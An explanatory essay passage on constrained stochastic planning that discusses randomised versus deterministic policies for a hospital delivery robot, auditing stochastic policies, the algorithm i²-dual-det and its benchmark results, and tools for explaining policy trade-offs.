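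The objection that like cases deserve like treatment is strongest when the policy decides what happens to a particular person. If a planner gives two patients with the same symptoms different treatments because of a random number, the choice isn't based on any difference between them. A lottery for a scarce organ also treats people differently, but its purpose is to give everyone a fair chance. In a C-SSP, the planner randomises to lower the primary cost, and any fairness is a side effect unless the designer has written it into the limits.

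Schmalz and Trevizan give four reasons why people want deterministic policies: ethical issues in medicine (Roijers and colleagues, 2013), the coordination of several agents (Dolgov and Durfee, 2005), accountability and explainability (Hong and Williams, 2023), and aviation regulations. For the last, they cite a 2020 paper on flight planning by Geißer and colleagues, including Thiébaux. She had therefore worked on an application where randomising could be unacceptable before she co-wrote the 2022 paper.

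Accountability is harder with a stochastic policy because a single trip is weak evidence of whether the robot followed it. An auditor can check a deterministic policy by comparing the robot's action with the one prescribed for that state. But when the approved policy is stochastic, a trip through the ward is consistent with both that policy and an operator who always uses the corridor. Ten deliveries are not enough to tell them apart, because always using the corridor leads to five ward crossings on average, and the approved policy leads to five or more about 8% of the time. Over a hundred deliveries, the approved policy averages 25 crossings and always using the corridor averages 50, so the two are very unlikely to be confused.

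A single public coin toss before each delivery would help, because the robot would then follow a known deterministic policy until it arrived. If the robot makes many deliveries, the hospital could instead have it alternate between the lift and the corridor, or between wards A and B. The averages would be the same, the staff would know what to expect, and the robot would only need to store its last choice. This weakens the case for randomising in routine work, although an agent that faces a decision only once cannot alternate.

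### Policies that never randomise

A designer who wants a deterministic policy can add a switch, set to 1 (on) or 0 (off), for each action in each state and allow only one switch per state to be on. The expected number of uses *x* of an action must then be at most a large number *M* times its switch. *M* is hard to choose. In the hospital, the robot calls the lift twice on average, so setting *M* to 1 would rule out the only deterministic policy within the limit, and the planner would wrongly report that none exists. If *M* is far too large, rounding errors can allow the policy to use a switched-off action slightly. Schmalz and Trevizan found a way to calculate a safe *M*, and a way to avoid *M* by using a standard feature of optimisation software that allows at most one number in a set to be nonzero.

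Schmalz and Trevizan combined these techniques with Thiébaux's i²-dual to make a deterministic version, i²-dual-det. They compared it with an algorithm by Hong and Williams, which first solves a series of problems with penalties and then goes through deterministic policies until it can prove that one is the best. On nine sets of 30 problems from Constrained Tireworld, a driving domain, the version of i²-dual-det without *M* solved 263 of the 270 problems, while Hong and Williams's algorithm solved 30. In Search and Rescue, i²-dual-det solved 26 of 120 problems and the other algorithm solved 109. Schmalz and Trevizan attribute this to the constraints in Search and Rescue, which are of a kind that suitable penalties can handle. Deterministic policies have become easier to compute, but how much easier depends on the problem.

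### Disagreement about the limits

People have to set the planner's limits, and they may disagree about the moral theory behind them. A consequentialist might weigh lost sleep against late medicine, while someone else might hold that the robot must never wake a patient for convenience. In 2025 researchers extended planning under uncertainty to compare policies under several moral theories at once, but somebody still has to choose how to combine the results. Robinson, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, argues in *The AI-design regress* (2025) that trying to avoid arbitrary choices in such cases leads to a regress, and that existing strategies for stopping it have trouble avoiding arbitrariness too.

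Thiébaux's later work helps with a more modest part of the problem, finding out what the choices are. *Explaining the Space of SSP Policies via Policy-Property Dependencies* (Steinmetz, Thiébaux and colleagues, 2024) takes a method for explaining trade-offs in planning and extends it to SSPs. The user lists properties that a policy might have, and the algorithm computes which of them exclude one another. For the hospital robot, "never enters the ward" excludes "takes less than 1.9 minutes on average", because only the lift policy avoids the ward and it takes two minutes.

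Steinmetz and colleagues prove that finding these conflicts is harder than solving the SSP. One of their methods searches for conflicts in a sequence and can give partial answers if the user stops it early, while the other does all the heavy computation in advance. This approach would let the hospital's managers see what they would give up under a stricter rule before they adopt it, but a patient who asks why the robot came through the ward on a particular night would need a different kind of explanation. ANU's repository record for the paper lists no funder. The subject fits TUPLES, which Thiébaux was coordinating at the time, but that alone doesn't establish that TUPLES funded the work.
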